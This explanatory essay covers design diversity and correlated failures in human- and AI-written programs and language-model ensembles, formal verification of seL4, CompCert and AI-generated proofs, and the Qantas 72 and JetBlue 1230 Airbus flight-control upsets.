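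A larger experiment led by NASA supported the original result. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), a group that included both Knight and his critic Kelly, studied 20 programs developed at four universities using a process close to the one UCLA recommended. According to the Knight and Leveson reply, the programs again did not fail independently. Voting among groups of three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

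Knight and Leveson objected to calculating a very low failure rate by multiplying the versions' failure rates, but they had never claimed that the method was useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could justify that multiplication at the reliability aircraft need, because a billion hours is too long to test two versions together, just as it is too long to test one.

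### Dissimilar software and processors in aircraft

Aircraft makers adopted software diversity without settling how much it helps. According to Littlewood and colleagues, as of 2001 Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families. Certification did not rely on this diversity, but it was an additional reason for confidence in aircraft that depended on software more than any earlier airliner had. The civil aviation guidelines of the time did not require diverse software, but they allowed manufacturers to offer it in place of some standard assurance work if they demonstrated its benefit.

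Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777. Teams building separate versions must not share ideas, and Boeing thought this rule would restrict conversation between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Ariane 501 gives this view some support, since two isolated teams working from the same incomplete specification might both have left the conversion unprotected.

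Both companies did use different types of processor in their redundant computers, which protects against design faults in the chips without anyone having to write the flight software twice.

As of 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure due to a software design fault in a system with diverse software, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. Versions had disagreed in operation, and some of these disagreements may have been software failures that the other version prevented from taking effect. Others may have come from brief hardware disturbances, which identical computers would also have tolerated. Littlewood and colleagues compare diversity to insurance because software quality varies a good deal between projects, and a second version protects against the first being unusually bad.

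### When AI writes the versions

The cost of writing a program several times has always limited design diversity. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can write code and have largely removed that obstacle. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, but used AI coding agents in place of students. The study covered 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

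More than half of these programs, 27, never failed. The others did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, they calculated the circle through all three, but a smaller circle may contain the points when the triangle they form is flat. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

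Majority voting among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful in practice. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for over half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so voting helped much less with the mistake many of them shared.

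*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering twelve models, five programming languages and 224 contest-style problems of medium difficulty. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures coincided most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, as one would expect if difficulty varies from input to input.

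### Shared errors among trained models

These experiments concern ordinary programs written by an AI. A learned component can itself make errors, and its developers can also make several versions of it. An ensemble is a group of trained models whose outputs the system combines, for example by averaging or voting. The models may differ in their random starting values, structure or training data. Eckhardt and Lee's equations apply unchanged if "a randomly chosen program" is replaced with "a randomly trained model".

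The largest measurements come from language models answering multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, the average was 60%. Each question there had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced 33% agreement. On the second, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

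Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

The 60% figure measures how often two models agree once both have failed, whereas the Eckhardt–Lee equation gives how often they fail together. Agreement matters for a voter because two models that give the same wrong answer can outvote a third that is right, while two different wrong answers leave a visible disagreement. The comparison with random choice makes the agreement look somewhat more surprising than it is. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, two models with nothing in common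 will often choose it.

Kim and colleagues also found that when one model marks another's answers, it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrates models that are less accurate than it is. A network that monitors another network has the same weakness.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures joint failure directly. In a pool of 15 leading models, all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mixed set and on 6 of 200 questions from a harder one, about 3% in both cases. If 15 models each missed a fifth of the questions independently, they would all miss the same one about three times in 100 billion. A rule that chooses among the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong, so no such rule could have scored above about 97%. All 15 models failed together far more often than one would expect from the average correlation between pairs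 of models. Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could capture how joint failures vary with the input.

A vote usually falls well short of that maximum. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. On about 14% of the questions, therefore, at least one model was right but the vote was wrong. The theory predicts that voting does harm on inputs like these, where most of the population errs. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing the vote with the best single model is a little unfair to the vote, since one learns which model is best only after marking the answers.

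*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly, in some cases because the test itself was flawed. As models improve, flawed questions make up a growing share of their remaining "errors", which may partly explain why accurate models agree more.

### Shared data and different sensors

Shared training data is a likely cause of joint failures, since developers draw on much of the same public text. It cannot be the whole explanation, because some inputs are hard for nearly anyone who attempts the problem. The students of 1986 had no common training set in this sense, yet their programs failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance.

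Networks can also fail together because of a gap in their training data. If every image used to train a group of networks shows a dry road, all of them may fail on snow, even though a person would find the scene easy. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, shared data makes the difficulty functions of different models alike, just as a shared method does for programmers. Training on images of snow would fix this weakness, but more data would not help with a picture too blurred for anyone to interpret.

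The existing measurements do not separate the two causes. Kim and colleagues found that models agree more when they share a developer or an architecture, but models that share neither may still share training data, which these features do not measure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly links differences in how models were produced to how much their failures coincide. A clear test would be to train two groups of models on separate data and compare joint failures within and between the groups. Kim, Ron, Nogueira and their colleagues worked with finished models, so they could not vary the data alone.

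Using different sensors varies the input as well as the component that processes it. Engineers call this functional diversity, and it is common in aircraft, which carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. Changing the input can prevent a failure even when the program stays the same. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Ammann and Knight took inputs on which one of the 1986 programs had failed, altered them slightly and ran the same program again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Small changes do not help when the program also fails on all the nearby inputs, as happened on Ariane 501.

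Sensors that work on different principles can differ much more. Low sun may blind a camera but not a laser scanner, and a camera may clearly see a dark surface that returns little laser light. Suppose that each condition occurs 1% of the time, and that the network behind the affected sensor then fails with probability 0.1. If the two conditions arise independently, both networks fail together once in a million uses, as multiplying their failure rates predicts. Two camera networks that each fail independently with probability 0.1 in low sun would fail together once in 10,000 uses.

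Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming that independently built versions fail independently. Using different sensors makes physical breakdowns less likely to coincide, but this does not hold for design faults in the processing, so they ask for positive evidence before a low correlation is assumed. The same caution applies to learned components. Fog scatters both daylight and laser light, so it can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and an object missing from the training data of both networks may confuse both. The studies of language models provide no figure for systems with different inputs, because all their models received the same text. Engineers would have to record how often the camera and the scanner fail together in the conditions where the system will operate.

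## Formally verified software: seL4 and CompCert

Engineers use design diversity to tolerate undiscovered faults, and formal verification to try to show that a program has no faults of a stated kind. The standard examples of verified software are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code. Researchers who searched verified programs for faults found very few in the proved parts and most in the specifications, the tools and the surrounding unproved code.

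### How a program proof works

A program proof shows that a program's implementation, its code, can do only what its specification allows. Computer scientists call this relation refinement. The specification states what the program has to do but may leave some choices to the implementation.

A conversion like the one that failed on Ariane 501 makes a small example. Suppose a routine receives a velocity v, a whole number, and has to return 20v as a 16-bit integer, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The specification has two parts:

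- Precondition: −1,000 ≤ v ≤ 1,000.
- Postcondition: the result equals 20v.

To save time, the programmer avoids multiplying by 20. The code calculates a = 16v and b = 4v, which a processor can do by shifting binary digits, and returns a + b. It stores all these numbers as 16-bit integers. The proof is as follows:

1. By the precondition, a lies between −16,000 and 16,000 and b between −4,000 and 4,000, so neither overflows.
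2. Their sum therefore lies between −20,000 and 20,000, so the addition does not overflow either.
3. Since nothing overflows, ordinary arithmetic applies, and a + b = 16v + 4v = 20v.

This proof covers all 2,001 permitted values of v at once. A tester could also try all 2,001 values, but a routine with two 64-bit inputs has about 3 × 10³⁸ input combinations, which is too many to test. A proof for that routine need not be longer than this one.

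If v could reach 5,000, the proof would fail at its first step, because 16 × 5,000 is 80,000. The proof works only for bounds up to 1,638. Anyone who uses the routine must also prove that v stays within the bound every time it is called. For Ariane 5, that second proof would have required information about the rocket's trajectory.

Most programs also keep data from one operation to the next, so proofs about them need invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every operation. For example, in a list whose entries point both forwards and backwards, if entry A points forward to B, then B must point back to A. The proof has to show that every operation preserves this invariant, including unrelated operations that might overwrite the list's memory.

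Proving refinement for such a program requires a relation between states of the code and states of the specification. The relation must hold at the start, and whenever it holds and the code takes a step, the specification must allow a step after which it still holds. By induction, the code never does anything the specification forbids, however long it runs.

In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker confirms every logical step. People or other software can find the steps by any method, because the checker rejects a proof that contains a mistake.

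### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

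The seL4 specification has two layers. In the abstract layer, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, must either idle or choose any task that is ready. The executable layer fixes a rule based on priorities and turns, and the C code implements that rule with queues in memory. The seL4 team proved that the C code refines the executable layer and that the executable layer refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract layer.

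| Part of the project | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code | 600 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving it correct | About 20 person-years |

About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

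If its assumptions hold, the theorem covers every possible behaviour of the programs that use the kernel, including malicious ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or enters an infinite loop, and that attackers cannot subvert the kernel with a buffer overflow, which writes data beyond the memory reserved for it.

Student projects and porting the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code compared an interrupt number with zero, although the hardware signals "no interrupt" with 255. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

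Verification restricted seL4's design. The kernel ran on a single processor, kept interrupts off most of the time and avoided some features of C. Some changes also took a lot of work to verify. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but it broke existing invariants and took about a person-year to verify.

Klein and colleagues listed what they had assumed and not proved:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
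- The hand-written assembly code is correct. It saves and restores the processor's registers, for example.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines of C, starts the kernel correctly.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including its store of memory-address translations.
- The hardware works as described.

The 8,700 lines include unverified boot code, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted only 7,500 lines of C as verified.

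The group later removed some of these assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, later proofs also cover system initialisation and more types of processor. An assumption about hardware always remains, because a proof is about a mathematical model of the processor, not the physical chip.

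The 2009 seL4 paper accepts that a proved program has the same bugs as its specification, but points out that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily. Proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them because of bugs. The proof could not reveal a mistake that both specifications shared.

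### CompCert and random testing

A compiler can turn a correct program into wrong machine code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program does. According to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the Dafny verification language project, the correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and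 silently generated wrong code for others.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs lay outside the verified passes. Six were in its front end, which reads the source program and was unverified at the time. In one, a program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert treated both numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the comparison came out false.

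Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which is too small to hold it. The description had left out the field's limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject the number, so the mistake caused no silent error. The proof was valid, but for a processor with wider fields than the real one.

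CompCert's developers responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the Csmith team as saying that it had found bugs in the middle end (the part that optimises the program) of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, the team could find no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version after about six CPU-years of testing.

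Ordinary compilers later improved greatly by the same measure. Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, tested CompCert 2.0 on a million random programs and version 2.1 on another million, and found no bugs. But the widely used compiler GCC produced wrong code only once in the first run, and neither GCC nor its competitor Clang did so in the second. A compiler that passes a million random tests probably fails on fewer than about three in a million programs of the same kind. CompCert's proof also covers programs that the generator never produces, which these tests can't check.

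*Keel* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Keel is a verified checker for proofs about small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it and an unverified checker on about 64 million altered inputs. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the tests exposed at least five bugs in the other checker. The developers note that such testing cannot strengthen a proof, but does test components that the proof assumes are correct, such as the compiler.

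### Faults in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers, which follow a protocol to work together even when messages are lost or a computer stops. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some bugs crashed servers, some returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the verification.

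In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Faria (2017) pointed out that the location of the bugs found in the study is more informative than their number. Faria quoted a passage placing the bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is unverified code that connects the proved program to its surroundings. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, despite searching for more than eight months. Protocols are the hardest part to test, because faults may appear only when messages arrive in an unusual order.

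Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how such bugs can coexist with a valid proof. The verified code relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages, and its developers rely on unverified tools to check the proof. The specification may also be too weak. For example, if it does not require the system to carry out each request at most once, a bank's server could withdraw money twice for one request without violating it.

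### Proofs written by AI

Program proofs are expensive, so developers long reserved them for small, critical programs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected large language models to change this. These models often produce false statements, but a false step in a proof does little harm because the proof checker rejects it and the model generates another.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, in which the AI model Claude wrote the proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Each fuzz test has a harness, a short program that passes an input to the library and may check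 the result. The team used the existing harnesses as specifications.

For 239 fuzz-test harnesses, Claude proved that the compiled program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors. They assume a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

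*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (EconoTimes and Smith, 2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof. A proof about an 18,000-instruction program took about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat. Some of the proofs therefore apply to repaired code, not the versions people were already using.

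Finishing normally is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4. A library that gave the wrong answer to every input could still finish normally, unless the harness checks the answers. Some harnesses do this, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and checking that the result matches the original, so the proof covers that property too. But a compressor that left its input unchanged would also pass this check.

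*Pre-QED* (2026) lists what a user of these proofs still has to trust: the harness, the models of the processor and of Linux, the proof checker, and the computer it runs on. People hardly need to read the proofs. However, the paper expresses doubt that programs written for fuzzing make good specifications.

AI systems have also proved more demanding properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind system proved security properties of the code behind the messaging protocol Signal. The proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors. Like the Anthropic proofs, both deal with machine code, so they don't rely on a compiler being correct.

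As proofs become easier to produce, specifications become the main difficulty. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case where researchers asked an AI model to translate a deliberately false argument into formal logic: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model defined x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

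They also cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this risk by using existing tests, but this meant they proved less. People guided the writing of the DeepMind system's specifications.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that developers should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and the parts they trust without proof. Readers used to assume that a proof concerned something worthwhile, because experts spent years on it and other specialists reviewed it. Keles argues that this assumption no longer holds when AI can produce proofs in bulk.

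### Systematic failure after a proof

A proof of correctness shows that w(x), the marker for a wrong answer in Pai's formula for failure probability, is 0 for every input that meets the precondition. If the specification is right and the hardware and other trusted parts work, then

P(failure) ≤ P(the input violates the precondition).

If all inputs meet the precondition, how often each one occurs doesn't matter, so the program can move to a new site without new tests of its failure rate. Its users only have to show that the inputs there meet the precondition.

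If the specification is wrong, a program can be proved correct and still give harmful answers. Engineers have to find such mistakes by review and by testing the complete system, as the Ariane board recommended. Nobody can write a full specification for a stop-sign detector, so proofs about neural networks cover narrower properties.

A proof also does not prevent hardware faults. If a stray particle changes a bit in memory, seL4 may enter a state that violates its invariants, and the theorem does not cover what happens next. Redundant computers protect against this, and a proof makes identical ones more useful because it rules out faults in the proved code that would stop them all at once. They can still fail together because of an error in their specification or unproved code, or a design fault in their processors.

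## Two Airbus upsets: Qantas 72 in 2008 and JetBlue 1230 in 2025

Two Airbus airliners, one flown by Qantas in 2008 and one by JetBlue in 2025, pitched nose-down in level cruise without a command from their pilots. Investigators found that the Qantas aircraft's flight-control software had mishandled false data from one unit, and a software weakness is also suspected in the JetBlue case. Stray particles may have triggered both upsets by altering data in a computer, but nobody has confirmed this for either flight.

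### Single event upsets and the defences against them

Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of secondary particles, including neutrons. A particle that strikes a chip may leave enough electric charge in a memory cell to turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If this does no lasting damage, it is called a single event upset. Neutrons are about 300 times as common at 40,000 feet as on the ground, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on the Qantas accident.

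Most upsets do no harm, because the program soon replaces the damaged value with a new one. An upset in the program's instructions can send the processor to the wrong place in the program. The computer then usually hangs, but other effects are possible and hard to predict. Upsets occur at random times, like other random hardware failures, but a new chip of the same type would be just as vulnerable. Restarting the computer normally clears the effect.

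In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a software engineer who helped write DO-178C, explains that airliners do not use the radiation-hardened chips common in satellites, because these chips are bigger, heavier and slower than ordinary ones and use more power. Daniels also describes the defences that aircraft use instead.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware find and correct a damaged bit. Suppose a memory holds four bits in a square, with 1 0 in the top row and 1 1 in the bottom row. For each row and each column, a check bit records whether the number of 1s is odd. If a particle changes the top-right 0 to 1, the check bits for the top row and the right-hand column no longer match, so the hardware can identify the damaged bit and change it back. A code this simple cannot repair the damage if one particle changes several bits at once.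 Real memories use codes that need fewer check bits. Error-correcting memory also does not protect values inside the processor.

Cross-checking between channels can also protect against upsets in the processor. Two channels that make the same calculation can detect an upset because their results differ, and with three channels, the two correct results can outvote the wrong one. The channels can be identical computers, because a particle normally strikes only one of them.

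Programmers can add protection in software. For the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If one copy became corrupted, the program restored it from another. The inversion let the program detect a fault that wrote the same pattern over all three copies. The program also counted the corruptions it found. Daniels suspects that upsets are frequent at cruising altitude but gives no figures.

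### Voting in the A330's flight controls

The Qantas aircraft was an A330, which has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. One primary computer acts as master and calculates the commands for all the control surfaces. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, with separate processors, memories and power supplies. Two teams wrote the software for these channels from the same specification. If the channels' results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer stops performing the affected function and another computer takes over.

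The comparison needs these tolerances because the channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so an exact comparison would keep shutting down healthy computers. A tolerance in time also allows the system to act briefly on a wrong value before it responds.

The aircraft also has three air-data units, which supply measurements such as airspeed, altitude and orientation. For most of these measurements, the flight computers use the median, or middle, value. If the units report 250, 251 and 900 knots, the median is 251, and it stays close to the true airspeed however wrong the third unit is. The computers used a different method for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

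### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. One air-data unit began to send spikes, or brief false values. Two minutes later the nose dropped suddenly. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

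According to the ATSB, the unit had probably attached the labels of some measurements to the values of others. It marked almost all its orientation data as invalid but sent the false air data, including angle of attack, as valid.

A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls, or loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high. They processed the three readings as follows:

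1. Every 40 milliseconds, they compared each reading with the median of all three.
2. If a reading differed too much for over a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. To control the aircraft, they normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and limited how fast it could change.
4. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
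5. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average once, without limiting its change or comparing the readings with the median.

The last step works for a lasting fault, because the computers have already excluded the faulty unit after one second and replaced it with unit 3. It also works for a single short spike, which has ended by then. It fails if a short spike starts the 1.2-second period and another is present when the period ends. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with these values:

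| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value used for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | about 2° | about 2° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | spike lasting under a second | about 2° | 2.3° (remembered) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (another spike) | 2.3° | about 26° |
| From about 1.6 seconds | about 2° | about 2° | falls gradually from 26° |

An angle of 26° would have meant a stall, so two protective functions together moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down) by 10°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch.

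Neither redundancy nor design diversity prevented this, because all three primary computers used the same procedure and the separate teams had worked from a specification that contained the flaw. The two channels disagreed only because they had read the spikes at slightly different moments, and this made the master computer give up control of the elevators after the pitch-down had begun. The second pitch-down disabled more functions, and the system changed to a simpler mode without one of the two protective functions. The ATSB therefore thought a long series of equally violent pitch-downs unlikely.

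### How the flaw entered the design

Airbus originally gave the A330 and A340 the A320's procedure, which had no 1.2-second memory. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, units 2 and 3 both gave wrong angles for a time, and the computers rejected the correct angle from unit 1. The sensors for units 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so unusual airflow there can cause errors in both. Airbus redesigned the procedure to deal with this common-cause failure, and the redesign introduced the flaw. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time that the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring.

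Airbus's safety analysts had considered whether a false angle could cause a pitch-down that the pilots could not counteract. They found that this could happen only if two air-data units gave wrong angles at the same time, and calculated the probability as below one in a billion per flight hour. They also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the computers could handle them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight. Northrop Grumman, which made the air-data units, had supplied a list of the ways they could fail, and the list did not include repeated undetected spikes.

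The ATSB thought that systematically checking all kinds of input, especially at the transitions between normal operation and the memory period, would probably have revealed the flaw. It was less confident about automated safety analysis, because such tools start from known types of failure. Formal verification could avoid this limitation by assuming that the faulty unit can send any sequence of values, but engineers would first have to specify that no such sequence may cause a pitch-down. The ATSB doubted that writing down such a general requirement would have led to more analysis, because Airbus already believed that the design met it. An attempt to prove that the design met the requirement would still have failed at the end of the memory period.

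### An acceptable failure rate

The ATSB knew of three occasions in over 128 million hours of operation when an air-data unit of this type had sent such spikes. Two involved the same unit on the same aircraft, first in September 2006 and then on flight 72. The third, in December 2008, involved another unit on another Qantas A330. Only flight 72 pitched down. In 2006 the spikes continued for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path, because no two spikes had the timing needed to cause a pitch-down.

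A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, so one pitch-down corresponds to a rate of at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. The ATSB classed the event as hazardous, not catastrophic. The elevator command was close to the largest the software could give, and the protective functions were weaker or inactive near the ground. In simulations just above 500 feet, pilots recovered easily. The permitted rate for a hazardous event is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, so the design met the certification target even though the event injured more than a hundred people. It did not meet Airbus's stricter aim of 10⁻⁹.

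A single event is weak evidence for such a low rate. If the true rate were 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, above the permitted limit, the expected number of pitch-downs in 28 million hours would be nearly five, but the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 5%. The ATSB called the flaw very undesirable despite the favourable figure.

The flaw was present on every flight, so the figure measures how often the software received two spikes with the spacing that triggered it. The figure would have risen if more air-data units had started sending such spikes, even with the same flight computers.

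### The unidentified trigger

Nobody found out what made the air-data unit send spikes. The ATSB considered a programming fault, corrupted software, a broken component, temperature and vibration, and found them all very unlikely. It also examined a powerful naval radio transmitter near Learmonth, which could have induced about 1/25,000 of the current the units were designed to withstand.

A particle strike was harder to exclude. The affected units' processor modules had no error-correcting memory, and neither Airbus nor the regulators specifically required resistance to such strikes when the A330 was developed. In 2005 Northrop Grumman had exposed units of this type to a neutron beam while investigating another problem. Some shut down and one had its software corrupted, but none sent spikes. These tests are limited evidence against a particle strike, because only one run used the same type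 of processor module as the affected units, and the beam did not cover the higher neutron energies found in the atmosphere.

An expert advised the ATSB to test the affected units with a broad range of neutron energies. Airbus and Northrop Grumman argued that the test was not worthwhile, because earlier tests had already shown the units to be susceptible and more common failures might interrupt the test before the rare one appeared. Radiation levels were normal on all three flights, but normal levels still include many neutrons. Chance strikes also do not easily explain why one unit was affected twice, unless that unit was unusually sensitive. The ATSB concluded that a rare event had probably acted on a marginal weakness in the hardware, but that there was too little evidence to say how likely a particle strike was.

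Airbus could still fix the flight computers. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new algorithm has no 1.2-second memory and adds more checks that the readings are consistent. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. These details are from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary text, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). A notice from the French investigation agency BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the autopilot corrected the pitch-down after four or five seconds. The crew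 diverted to Tampa.

An A320 has two elevator-aileron computers, or ELACs, which help control pitch and roll. According to the BEA notice, the pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching from one to the other. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it, according to the airline's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC software with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order covered 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, of which about 550 needed the change. The work took three hours per aircraft.

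Airbus and the regulators acted quickly because the event could have been much worse. They warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA added that the aircraft might then be unable to continue safe flight and landing, which is a catastrophic outcome. US guidance allows no single failure to be catastrophic, so if one particle could have caused that outcome, a low failure rate would not have made L104 acceptable.

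In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install approved versions other than L103+. It also clarified which units the ban covers.

### Official statements and conjecture about JetBlue 1230

Airbus, EASA and the NTSB have described the cause in different terms. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) reports a vulnerability in one type of ELAC hardware running L104 "in case of exposure to solar flares". Airbus added that earlier software on the same hardware was not affected. This wording does not mean that a flare occurred during flight 1230.

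EASA's 2026 directive calls an ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor, and the NTSB's text describes a concern about the ELAC's software design in the same terms. Neither document attributes the upset to radiation. In a separate notice, EASA referred to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". The NTSB examined the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, and sent other components to their makers for testing. It had apparently not published a final report by early December 2026.

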